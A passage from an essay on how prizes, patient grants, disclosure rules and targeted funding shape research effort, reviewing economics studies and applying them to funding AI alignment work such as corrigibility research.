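Players on a fixed wage explored less methodically than those paid only from later profits. Of the fixed-wage players, 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the other group. Among players who shared in the profits throughout, the more risk-averse were less likely to find the best strategy.

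These differences are large, but a session took about an hour, and the experimenters had ensured that there was a better strategy to find. An alignment researcher may spend three years on a new approach that turns out to be worse than the old one. The experiment supports Manso's prediction about which kind of pay encourages exploration, but provides little evidence about how large the effect would be in a real laboratory.

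*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for a similar effect among American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints researchers for five years and lets them change projects freely. Its first review is lenient, and researchers who lose their appointment get two more years of declining support. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are shorter and pay for specific projects, and reviewers are less forgiving of failure. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway, and the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

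Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 Howard Hughes investigators with 348 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and adjusted for differences in their earlier work. They estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment led to 39% more papers, and 97% more papers among the most-cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. Their output exceeded the prize winners' only after four or five years.

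The institute did not choose its investigators at random, and it may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The investigators also had more money and prestige than scientists on standard grants, and did not publish more papers per dollar. The blog Nintil suggests the effect may be too large to be true and expresses doubt that the model would work beyond a small elite. The extra failures are still some evidence for the theory, because simply picking the best scientists would not be expected to produce more failures.

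Howard Hughes pays its researchers in advance, so this study is better evidence for patient grants than for prizes. Like a patient grant, a prize for a distant result doesn't penalize early failures, but contestants without another income would run out of money after a few of them. A donor could follow Manso's advice more closely by supporting a team for several years and promising a large award if the work proves important. An annual best-paper prize would probably have the opposite effect if researchers relied on it for their income, because it would reward early success.

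### Secrecy and haste

Researchers who compete for a prize also have a reason to hide their progress. Suppose a team has proved a key step towards a theorem and has a 50% chance of winning a $250,000 prize, while its only rival has a 10% chance. If the team published the step, its chance would fall to 35% and its rival's would rise to 40%. Publishing would raise the chance that somebody proves the theorem from 60% to 75%, but it would reduce the team's expected winnings by $37,500, so the team keeps the step secret.

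Fear of losing a race can also make work worse. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out protein structures and deposit them in a public database with objective measures of quality. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that racing was at least part of the cause.

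A prize for the first valid result could encourage teams to rush their work. Judges would find this hard to detect because alignment research has no standard measure of quality. A sponsor could let everyone who submits a valid result within three months of the first share the prize. Teams would then lose less by checking their work, but the sponsor would sometimes pay for the same result twice.

### Paying people to share

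The sponsor in the example could buy the key step from the team and publish it. It would have to offer more than $37,500, and its expected spending on the prize would also rise by $37,500, because someone would be more likely to win. If the theorem is worth $1 million, the higher chance of a proof is worth $150,000, so the sponsor would come out ahead if it paid less than $112,500 for the step.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effects of sharing code during a two-week programming contest with $6,000 in prizes. They divided 733 people who had signed up on TopCoder into three groups of similar skill and asked them to write a program for analysing genetic sequences. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code. In another, everyone could see each program as soon as its author submitted it. The top five contestants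 in that group said whose code they had used, and those people received half of the group's prize money. The third group started sharing after a week.

| | No sharing | Sharing in the second week | Sharing throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing reduced participation and effort. Contestants who shared their code throughout reported working 10 hours each, compared with 14 in the group that never shared. The sharing group still produced the best program, because its members could improve on one another's code. They also quickly converged on a few promising approaches, whereas contestants who couldn't see one another's work tried a wider range.

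Boudreau and Lakhani tested each set of rules only once, and they warn that the higher scores may not carry over to other problems. The contestants could also measure their progress within minutes, which alignment researchers often can't. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research for policymakers, concludes that early sharing is probably more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that secrecy until the end may be better when they don't. On this view, a contest to improve a known method for detecting deception should require early sharing, while a contest like ARC's, where nobody knew what a solution would look like, should let people work separately first.

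The experiment also shows one way to divide the money. The winners reported whose code they had used, and their answers did not affect their own winnings, so they had no direct reason to lie. With a larger prize, friends could agree to credit one another, so judges would have to check the claims against the code. Such checks would be harder for a theoretical paper, where an important idea can leave no obvious trace.

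The same method could reward people who build tools, such as sets of test questions or software for inspecting models, by giving them a share of the prize when a winning entry relied on their work. But many useful tools contribute only a little to each of hundreds of projects, so a grant to maintain them would probably be simpler.

Reporting a failure is valuable when it stops other people from repeating it. If each of five teams has a 30% chance of trying an approach that would cost $20,000 and fail, a convincing report of the failure saves $30,000 on average. Researchers have little reason to write one for a contest that rewards only success. But a sponsor that offers $5,000 for every failed experiment will receive many that were badly done or that nobody expected to work. The sponsor could ask researchers to register their plans beforehand, and promise to pay only for experiments that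 reviewers consider worth trying. Reviewing the plans would bring back some of the work of assessing grant applications.

Grant-makers can get openness more cheaply because they can make it a condition of funding. Boudreau and Lakhani recount that the Human Genome Project got more than a thousand scientists to release their data within 24 hours in return for stable funding. Those scientists could share safely because their income did not depend on finishing first. AI agents that work for a single sponsor, like the ones Chen and colleagues used, can also share everything without payment, though they may still converge on the same few ideas.

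### Moving researchers to a new problem

A sponsor may want a prize to attract people to a neglected problem, but established scientists are expensive to move. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction required a large amount of expected funding. This makes sense because a scientist who switches gives up some of the value of her equipment, contacts and years of reading. But the paper also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

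A $14,000 award is therefore unlikely to persuade the head of a successful laboratory to take up corrigibility. It might persuade a doctoral student who has not yet chosen a topic, or someone whose work is already closely related. For example, Thornley's move from population ethics to the shutdown problem may have been easier because both draw on the theory of rational choice. A sponsor can also change what people work on without choosing the topic. Howard Hughes investigators moved further from their earlier subjects than the comparison group did, although nobody told them what to study.

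Prizes might also attract people by showing that a topic is important. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics whose researchers had not. Over the following five to ten years, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers. They grew faster if the prize carried money or rewarded recent work.

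This does not prove that the prizes caused the growth. Committees look for work they expect to become important, and a prizewinning discovery also attracts researchers by itself. For example, other teams wrote papers following up Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, although it had not won a prize. If it had, those papers would have looked like an effect of the prize. Comparing topics with similar past growth removes only part of this problem, because experts on a committee may recognise a promising topic before publications on it increase.

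Even if a prize makes a topic grow, it may add little value when the researchers it attracts leave other useful work. If a prize moves ten researchers from interpretability to corrigibility, and the value of each one's work rises from $100,000 to $120,000 a year, the gain is $200,000 a year. Counting only the new corrigibility research would put it at $1.2 million. If the sponsor has misjudged which topic matters more, the prize does harm. The gain is usually larger when the newcomers would otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI safety.

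A group of sponsors could test whether prizes draw researchers to neglected problems by listing ten that they consider equally important and offering prizes for five chosen at random. If those five then attracted more researchers than the others, the prizes would be the likely cause, though with ten problems the test could detect only a large effect. The sponsors could also ask the newcomers what they had worked on before, to learn whether the prizes had brought people into alignment research or only moved them around within it.
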